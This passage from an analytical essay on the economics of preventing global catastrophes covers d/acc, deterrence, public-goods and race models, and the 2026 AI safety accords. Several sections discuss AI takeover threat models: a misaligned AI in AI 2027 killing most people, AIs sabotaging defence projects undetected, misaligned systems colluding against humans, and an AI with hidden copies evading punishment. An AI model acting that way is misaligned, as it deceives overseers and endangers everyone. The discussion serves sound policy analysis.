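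Herd's conclusion also depends on the number of owners. In *Fear of centralized power vs fear of misaligned AGI*, he wrote that a world with a hundred such powers would be too unstable to last more than a few years. Suppose this means an even chance of disaster within three years. In the model with a hundred owners, each would then have about a 0.23% chance per year of causing a disaster. With nine owners and the same individual risk, the chance of disaster would reach 50% after 33 years. This fits his view that a handful of governments might survive for a while, though not indefinitely. He notes that the world has so far survived with nine nuclear powers.

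### Defensive acceleration

Buterin proposes speeding up technologies that make attacks less effective, an approach he calls "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. In Wiblin and Harris's *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration* (2024), he divides these technologies into four categories, including biological defences, such as vaccine platforms, and resilient infrastructure, such as the Starlink satellite network.

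CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin warns we need decentralized defenses to handle AI risks* reports that Buterin has also suggested a way to pay for some of this, by making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A company that left its servers poorly protected would then have to pay for some of the harm to outsiders, as a factory does when it is charged for pollution. The incentive to protect servers would be weaker for the worst disasters, because no company could pay for the damage and the courts might no longer exist to order payment.

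Buterin made a more detailed case in July 2025, in a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In the scenario's worse ending, a misaligned AI that governments and companies trust kills nearly everyone in 2030, mostly with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers but hardly changes everyone else's defences, even though medicine in the scenario cures cancer and ageing by 2029. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the reply with his comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

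Buterin estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. If these effects are independent, together they cut transmission by a factor of 18. A disease that would otherwise spread from each infected person to 15 others would then spread to 0.83 on average and die out. Without the immediate warnings, it would spread to 2.5 and keep growing. These are rough guesses, but they show that several moderate measures together might stop an outbreak that none could stop alone.

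A group living together in one territory could install most of these defences for itself. If each case there infected fewer than one other person on average, an imported case would cause only a small outbreak, whatever the group's neighbours did. Members scattered among other people would also depend on their neighbours' ventilation and testing.

He thinks computer security will eventually favour defenders as well, because developers will be able to use AI to find flaws before they release a program. His evidence is an AI-generated survey in which the number of bugs per thousand lines of code falls over time. That is a weak basis for a forecast, though in the earlier model of software flaws, defenders also have the advantage once both sides are good enough at finding them.

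To resist persuasion by a hostile AI, people would use their own AI to check what they read and hear. Buterin thinks their AI could help even if it were slightly less capable than the hostile one. In an emergency, it might be enough to give such systems to the politicians, officials and programmers who make the main decisions.

Buterin says that even with these measures, a biological war with AI would be extremely dangerous, and that they do not cover mirror life or mosquito-sized drones. But an AI with a comfortable position might not attack if it thought the attack could fail. A group might therefore gain a good deal from defenses that worked only some of the time, provided the AI had something to lose.

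### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular plan of attack, but doubts that anyone would be able to do the preparation. In his scenario, the leading companies merge with their rivals or drive them out of business. The only AI systems able to design the defences are then misaligned, and they can sabotage the work or do it badly. Abram Demski makes the same objection and adds that having hundreds of AI companies might not help if they all used similar methods and data.

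Tom Davidson is more hopeful that people would notice the sabotage. They could ask human experts for the fifty most promising defensive projects, compare that list with the AI's, and become suspicious if the AI had missed a very good idea. Kokotajlo thinks an AI could fund many impressive projects while neglecting the few that threatened its plans, and that people would disagree about whether this was evidence of bad intent. Davidson's test seems useful, but it depends on the experts recognising the best ideas without much help from AI.

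They also disagree about how much of a lead is dangerous. Kokotajlo fears that an aligned AI six months behind would lose. Davidson thinks six months might not matter much, because building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years. Lukas Finnveden adds that several misaligned systems might cooperate against humans and divide the gains. If so, competition between developers would protect people only if at least one developer had a system that people could trust.

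Eliezer Yudkowsky questions whether people would build the defences in time even if they could. He points out that nobody made an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. This is one example, but a fair challenge to the idea that useful defences appear automatically as technology improves.

The two sides partly agree. Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else keeps up, so he wants AI capabilities to spread. He thinks that making one supposedly friendly AI dominant could remove everyone's protection if it turned out to be unfriendly. He also thinks that slowing down the most advanced AI would help by giving people more time to prepare. Kokotajlo also dislikes the idea of a single dominant AI, but wants international coordination to make sure that the most powerful systems are aligned.

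Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", meaning that he prefers protecting potential victims to stopping every potential attacker. Kokotajlo also prefers protection when it is available, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they cannot make everyone impossible to kill. One advantage of protection is that a careful group can buy some for itself, whereas stopping attackers in other countries requires those countries' permission or a great deal of power.

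### Stability among many powers

Countries and companies often live peacefully beside rivals that they could hurt, even when nobody rules over both. A simple calculation suggests why. If a secret attack would gain G when it succeeds and cost the attacker L when somebody detects it, and the chance of detection is q, then attacking pays only if

q < G / (G + L)

If G is 10 and L is 30, a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter the attack. Suppose each step of the plan has a 5% chance of exposing it. A plan with six steps then has about a 26% chance of exposure, so it is not worthwhile. If better defences halve G to 5, even a four-step plan is not worthwhile. Large attacks usually take more steps than small ones, so they are often easier to deter.

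This is a good argument for cheap defence and careful monitoring among rivals who have something to lose. It is much weaker if the attacker can escape punishment. If L falls from 30 to 1, the chance of detection has to reach 91% to deter an attack, and a plan with 46 steps could still be worthwhile for the attacker. This might be true of an AI that has hidden copies or whose attack would leave nobody able to punish it. The threat of punishment also fails to deter people who want destruction for its own sake, and the calculation doesn't apply to accidents.

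### Resilience as a national advantage

A country has more reason to invest in its own protection against harms that would leave most of the world working. In the RAND paper on resilience, Jackson describes four possible futures. AI brings large benefits in all of them, but the harm from accidents and misuse is small in the best future and far exceeds the benefits in the worst. In the middle two, harm and benefits are nearly equal, and the second country to get advanced AI eventually does better than the first if it reduces the harm it suffers by 5%.

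Resilience can help a country that adopts AI later overtake the leader when accidents consume most of the gains, but it is only a small advantage when accidents are rare. In an invented example, AI brings the leader 100 a year in benefits and 98 in costs, while a rival that starts five years later has the same benefits and costs of 93.1. The leader gains 2 a year and the rival gains 6.9, so the rival's total net gain overtakes the leader's about seven years after the leader started. If the leader's costs were only 20 and the rival's 19, the rival would not catch up until 405 years after the leader started.

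Jackson considers harms ranging from minor failures to repeated national disruption, but deliberately leaves out human extinction and global destruction. In the worst future he considers, a country's survival might depend on whether it could shield itself, and countries that made little use of AI would suffer from other people's accidents without benefits to offset them.

Even within this range, protection is not wholly private. Jackson warns of a "weakest-link problem", in which firms hesitate to protect themselves because failures elsewhere could still reach them through shared networks. The same difficulty arises in Kunreuther and Heal's model. Jackson uses the CrowdStrike incident, in which a security company's error disrupted its customers and others connected to them, to show how far one firm's mistake can spread. He recommends limits on what AI agents can do, ways to cut off a misbehaving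 system, and manual alternatives for essential services. Most of these work even when no one knows who caused the problem, which is a considerable advantage over threats of retaliation.

### Deterring rival projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", a form of deterrence that they think may soon exist between major powers. The name is modelled on the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligent AI, its rivals could threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The sabotage could range from secret interference and cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres, though the paper states that it is not recommending such attacks. The aim is a stable standoff in which no state starts a project that others would feel compelled to stop.

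Sabotage could prevent the harm, whereas ordinary retaliation punishes it afterwards, when there might be nobody left to respond. But sabotage requires a lot of information and restraint. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several conditions. States need clear limits that others can monitor, and the ability and will to act when somebody crosses them. Security at AI projects must be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists, but weak enough for rival states to see what is happening and interfere. Staying between those two levels may be hard, particularly if AI itself improves computer security.

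*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race, but warns that it could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missile strikes. A government would then have to choose between starting a war and accepting a rival's dominance, perhaps relying on uncertain intelligence about the rival's progress.

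This kind of deterrence also leaves out many of the people a careful group has to fear, because it depends on states recognising a threat and wanting to keep what they have. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore propose separate nonproliferation measures to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Threats also cannot directly deter a company from releasing a dangerous system by mistake, although fear of sabotage might make its government supervise it more closely.

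A group too small to deter anyone would benefit, without contributing anything, if the great powers deterred each other from reckless projects. But it would have little say in which projects they tried to stop. A major power might act quickly against a rival's bid for dominance while tolerating a careless laboratory in a friendly country. It might also accept a 5% chance of catastrophe to avoid falling behind, whereas the small group would accept almost no risk.

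The group could offer to host monitoring equipment or join an alliance in exchange for some influence over the rules. A small state with skilled hackers might sabotage a project by itself. That would help only until another project reached the same point, and each act of sabotage would risk retaliation from a much stronger country.

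## When it pays one group to protect everyone

A group that cannot shield itself well enough from a catastrophe could try to pay for preventing it worldwide instead. Because nobody can be excluded from that protection, others may "free ride", or benefit without contributing. But the group can still gain by paying for all of it, as with deflecting an asteroid, if its own benefit exceeds the cost.

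### A national case for paying

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the United States government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes for the sake of its own citizens, even if it gives no weight to foreigners or future generations. Their calculation has four steps.

1. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. The combined risk is 1 − (0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17% per century and 1.85% per decade.
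2. A ten-year programme would cost less than $400 billion and lower the risk for the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. It would include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety.
3. The catastrophes in question would kill at least five billion of the world's fewer than nine billion people. If Americans were as likely to die as anyone else, the programme would save about 181,500 of them on average.
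4. The lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses for the value of a life is $7 million, which makes those lives worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, that is $646 billion.

The value of a life here comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to save, on average, one life.

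By this estimate, the United States would gain $246 billion if it paid the full $400 billion cost itself, and $646 billion if other countries paid. It therefore has a reason to wait for them, even though paying alone would be worthwhile. Whether a group gains by paying alone also depends on its population. On the same assumptions, prevention would be worth only about $10 billion to five million people as rich as Americans, far less than the programme would cost them. It would be worth about $1.6 trillion to 800 million such people, four times the cost.

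### Objections to the inputs

The estimates of risk are mostly expert judgement, because no catastrophe on this scale has happened. If the true risk were a tenth as large and the programme removed the same fraction of it, the benefit would fall to about $65 billion and the programme would fail the test. Shulman and Thornley also acknowledge that the nuclear figure is in doubt, because some scientists question whether a nuclear war would cause a global famine. Leaving nuclear war out lowers the risk for the decade only from 1.85% to about 1.35%.

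They offer little direct evidence that the programme would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Instead they ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them, which would remove about a twentieth of the danger. This seems plausible, but part of the programme depends on other countries, and American money cannot guarantee their cooperation. The benefit covers the cost as long as the reduction is at least 0.06 percentage points.

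The value of a life is also open to dispute. Some American researchers judge medical treatments by whether they cost less than $50,000 per year of healthy life. Shulman and Thornley consider that figure outdated and use $100,000 instead, which gives a benefit of $412 billion, barely enough to cover the programme's cost. At $50,000, the benefit would be about $206 billion, so the programme as a whole would cost more than it is worth, though its most effective parts might still be worth funding.

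Other inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is a better estimate. With that estimate, the Department of Transportation's main figure of $11.8 million per life, and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than twenty times the cost.

A less obvious assumption is that Americans would be as likely to die as anyone else. If good shielding halved their chance of dying, the benefit would fall to $323 billion, less than the cost. A group that can protect itself well therefore has less reason to protect everyone.

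Their most persuasive argument relies on the cost of an ordinary pandemic, so accepting it doesn't require forecasting the end of civilization. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would then be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic part of the programme would cost. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so this would mean preventing one in five of them.

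Similar calculations can justify much larger budgets. *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a public lecture published by the Australian Treasury, cites the economist Jones's work on how much to spend on reducing existential risk from AI. In some versions of his model, spending 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight, and in his main version the figure is above 8%. The lecture attributes the low level of actual spending partly to free riding, since each government can hope that others will pay for safer laboratories and stronger controls on AI. If Shulman and Thornley are right, free riding cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States would be neglecting protection that is worth its cost even if no other country contributed.

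### Why the most worried ally pays the most

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, explained how free riding affects the way countries split the cost of a defence that benefits them all. Their example has two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that D units of defence are worth 20√D to Big Atlantis and 10√D to Little Atlantis, and that each unit costs 1.

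| Arrangement | Units paid for by Big and Little | Net gain to Big | Net gain to Little |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 100 and 25 | 100 | 25 |
| Alliance, each country acts for itself | 100 and 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Agreement to buy 225, with Big paying two thirds | 150 and 75 | 150 | 75 |
| Agreement to buy 225, with Little paying 40 | 185 and 40 | 115 | 110 |

Once Big Atlantis has bought 100 units, another unit is worth only half its cost to Little Atlantis, which therefore buys nothing. Big Atlantis pays the full cost but gets only two thirds of the benefit. The allies also get too little defence, because their combined gain would be largest at 225 units. Little Atlantis would refuse even a split of the cost of those units in proportion to benefits, because it does better by free riding, so Big Atlantis has to offer it a discount.

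Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on the fourteen NATO members for which they had 1964 figures. The United States spent 9.0% of its national income on defence, while Luxembourg spent 1.7%. The correlation between a country's rank by income and its rank by share spent on defence was 0.49, which supports the theory only moderately. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest share, 7.7%, partly because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. A country is less likely to free ride when the spending brings it private benefits.

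Boyer (1990) pointed out in *A simple and untraditional analysis of western alliance burden‐sharing* that the theory also assumes allies decide without consulting each other, produce only one public good, and are equally efficient at producing it. Real allies can specialise and bargain, so a country that spends little on soldiers may be contributing in another way.

How much an ally pays for defence depends on how much it values it, and size is only one reason to value it highly. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that if two allies had equal incomes but one was more worried about the enemy, the worried one would bear more than its share. A careful group with a tenth of the world's resources could therefore end up in the position of Big Atlantis because it cares more about catastrophe than richer countries do.

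### What one payer can supply

Paying the full cost works only if money from one source can produce the protection. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three ways that separate contributions can combine.

| Rule | What determines the protection | Protective example | What a single rich payer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | The total of all contributions | Vaccinations that slow an epidemic | Pay for more of them anywhere that allows it |
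| Best shot | The largest contribution | The design of a vaccine | Supply it alone |
| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | Safeguards at every laboratory that keeps a dangerous pathogen | Improve its own, and others' only with consent |

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the same rules with a city's defences. The city's protection depends on the sum of efforts if a wall's strength comes from all the work put into it, on the weakest link if attackers can climb over the lowest point, and on the best shot if there are several walls and only the highest one counts.

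Hirshleifer found that free riding causes a smaller shortfall under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and a larger one under the best-shot rule. Suppose a vaccine design costs 10 and would be worth 3 to each of ten countries. No country will pay for it alone, even though it is worth 30 in total. Now suppose each country must spend 1 on its own laboratories, and each gains 3 only if all of them do. Nobody can free ride, because a country that skips its share loses its own benefit along with everyone else's.

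That is encouraging only if every country cares enough. If safe laboratories were worth 0.5 to one of the ten, it would not spend 1 on them, and the other nine would gain nothing. In Varian's model, the contributor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of protection under the sum and best-shot rules, and the contributor with the lowest ratio sets it under the weakest-link rule. If costs vary between countries, adding countries makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a newcomer may have a lower ratio than any existing member.

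A rich group can thus give the world a vaccine design without anyone's permission, but it cannot install a missing safeguard in another country's laboratory unless that country lets it in. Money may still help. In the ten-country example, the reluctant country would lose 0.5 by complying, while the other nine would each gain 2, so they could easily pay it to comply.

Brooks argues in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that economists apply the weakest-link rule too readily. Hirshleifer's main example was an island where each owner builds a dyke along part of the shore, and the lowest dyke determines whether everyone floods. Brooks points out that a careful owner could also build a dyke between his land and his neighbour's. If two people each own half of a square island, the careful owner would need a dyke as long as three sides of the square instead of two. He would pay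 50% more but no longer depend on his neighbour.

His objection is good where a group can build such an inner wall, as American Samoa did when its quarantine kept out the influenza on neighbouring islands. But nobody can build one against soot in the stratosphere, and for a group whose members live among other people, the extra cost may be far more than 50%. Brooks also shows that cooperation saves money even when separate protection works, since the two owners would build five sides of dyke separately but only four together.

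### A careless neighbour

When separate protection works only partly, a neighbour's carelessness can persuade a careful group to give up its own precautions. In Kunreuther and Heal's airline model, where p is an airline's own risk of a loss L and q is the risk from a careless neighbour, the airline's precautions are worth

pL if the neighbour is careful, and p(1 − q)L if the neighbour is careless

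In another of Kunreuther and Heal's examples, p is 0.2, q is 0.1, L is 1,000 and precautions cost 185. Precautions are worth 200 to an airline if its neighbour is careful, but only 180 if its neighbour is careless. The next table shows the airline's expected cost.

| | Neighbour careful | Neighbour careless |
|---|---|---|
| Airline careful | 185 | 285 |
| Airline careless | 200 | 280 |

The two airlines could both settle into being careful, which would cost each of them 185, or careless, which would cost each 280. In either case, neither would gain by changing its behaviour alone. So two airlines that both prefer safety can remain careless because each expects the other to be careless.

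This is a problem of trust, and a believable promise would solve it. The problem is harder if precautions cost 220, because each airline then saves money by being careless whatever the other does. Both would still be better off if both were careful (a cost of 220 each instead of 280), but a promise is not enough because each would be tempted to break it.

With more airlines, a few that take precautions can sometimes lead the rest to do the same. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, studied the smallest coalition that can do this and showed that it is also the cheapest. With ten airlines and the other numbers unchanged, three that commit to precautions are enough. Precautions are then worth about 187 to each of the others, slightly more than they cost, and their value rises with every airline that joins.

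With the same numbers, the computer network, where one infected machine can infect all the others, would require a coalition of nine. A single careless machine lowers the value of everyone else's precautions to 180, so the last owner will pay only after all the others have. A careful tenth of the world might start a movement towards safety if the danger resembled transferred luggage, but would need nearly everyone to agree first if it resembled the network.

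### The most reckless player

Precautions in these examples cost money but do not make anyone fall behind a rival. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, the economist Polborn (2025) models a race in which precautions can put a player behind. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions give the player a better chance of winning a prize, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. The risk depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses.

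A player that is stricter than its most reckless rival therefore gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. It does better to relax its restrictions to match that rival's. In equilibrium, all players are equally reckless, and their level of recklessness depends only on the player that wants the prize most relative to its fear of catastrophe, no matter how many careful groups there are.

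In Polborn's numerical example, the most reckless player values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe. With two players and a moderate advantage from looser restrictions, the chance of catastrophe is about 7%. If the advantage is ten times as decisive, the chance rises to 42%. Both figures are for the safest equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which everyone is as reckless as possible, because nobody gains by being the only one to hold back.

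Polborn also finds that two rivals are more dangerous than many, because in a larger field a small increase in recklessness is less likely to win the prize. This is consistent with the model of a hundred holders, because that model gives each holder a separate chance of causing a catastrophe, while Polborn's players all risk crossing the same threshold. He also assumes that the most reckless player stays the same as the field grows, but a newcomer might be more reckless than anyone already there. If two players valued winning at a hundredth of the loss, the chance of catastrophe would be about 7% even in the more decisive race. A third player that valued winning at a tenth of the loss would raise it to 39%.

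The model probably makes restraint look more hopeless than it is, because every player in it can build an equally powerful technology. If the most reckless player were far behind, it might loosen its restrictions without winning the race or causing a catastrophe.

### Paying, bargaining and compelling

A group that cannot make itself safe through its own actions has to change how others act, and paying them is the least hostile way to do so. In the example of two careless airlines, a subsidy of slightly more than 5 would make precautions worthwhile for the second airline. The first airline would then spend 185 on its own precautions and 5 on the subsidy, and save 90. Shulman and Thornley mention that the United States could pay other countries large fees for permission to monitor their water supplies for new pathogens, though they consider this too expensive for voters to accept.

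Payment works best when the other side is poor or indifferent. In the model of a hundred holders, a careful group that paid ninety others to become perfectly safe would raise everyone's chance of surviving ten years from 37% to 91%, even if the last nine refused. The group would have to check that the holders had changed their behaviour. Payment might also encourage new threats from people who noticed that danger was profitable. It is least promising in a race for a great prize, because the group would have to offer something worth as much as the chance of winning.

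A group that cannot exclude others from the safety it provides can still bargain with things it can withhold, such as its business. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the International Air Transport Association could require its members to screen all bags and allow them to refuse bags from airlines that do not. A careful group could similarly make trade, investment or access to its computer chips depend on laboratory inspections.

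A careful group would bargain from a weak position if it threatened to stop preventing catastrophes, because everyone knows it wants prevention more than they do. Olson and Zeckhauser observed that a large ally similarly cannot credibly threaten to abandon the common defence, because it would suffer most from doing so. In a race, an agreement to share the benefits of the technology whoever won might work better, because each competitor would gain less from being reckless. In Polborn's example, making the advantage a tenth as decisive lowers the chance of catastrophe from 42% to 7%.

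A government's most reliable method at home is to compel others to be careful. A fine of slightly more than 5 would make both airlines careful, and neither would have to pay it. Each might welcome such a law because it would also bind the other. Varian shows that under the weakest-link rule, making everyone pay for the harm they cause is not enough in general to produce the right amount of care. Courts also need to set a standard of care and hold liable only those who fall below it. They must then find out who was at fault, which can be slow. Investigators took many months to trace the bag that carried the bomb onto Pan Am flight 103. The worst catastrophes might leave no courts, so the law would have to punish the carelessness that could lead to them before it did any harm.

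A government cannot fine a laboratory in another country. It can threaten or attack, but that risks a war, and a group with a tenth of the world's resources would usually need powerful allies. A group that can neither pay nor compel others has to rely on international agreements, which protect it only to the extent that those who could cause a catastrophe sign and comply.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

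Governments and AI companies announced two such agreements in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and six American companies signed an accord at the White House. The companies were Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight.

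Kanchwala writes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules, but Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

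The Paris Call followed on 9 November, signed by six countries and ten companies (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The signatories acknowledged that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of AI alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They promised shared alerts about serious incidents, ways to shut systems down, and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacked teeth.

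OpenAI and Anthropic signed both agreements. Google and Meta signed only the White House accord, while Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed only the Paris Call. The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call, and no Chinese company signed the White House accord. Neither agreement covers laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens, except perhaps in their use of AI.

These gaps matter less for promises to issue alerts than for promises to test. An alert from a single signatory can help everyone who hears it, including countries that signed nothing. Testing is closer to a weakest link, because careful tests at six companies do not make a seventh company's system safe. If Polborn's model is right, a capable developer outside the agreements would also pressure the signatories to relax their own standards, and voluntary promises would do little to keep them from doing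 so.
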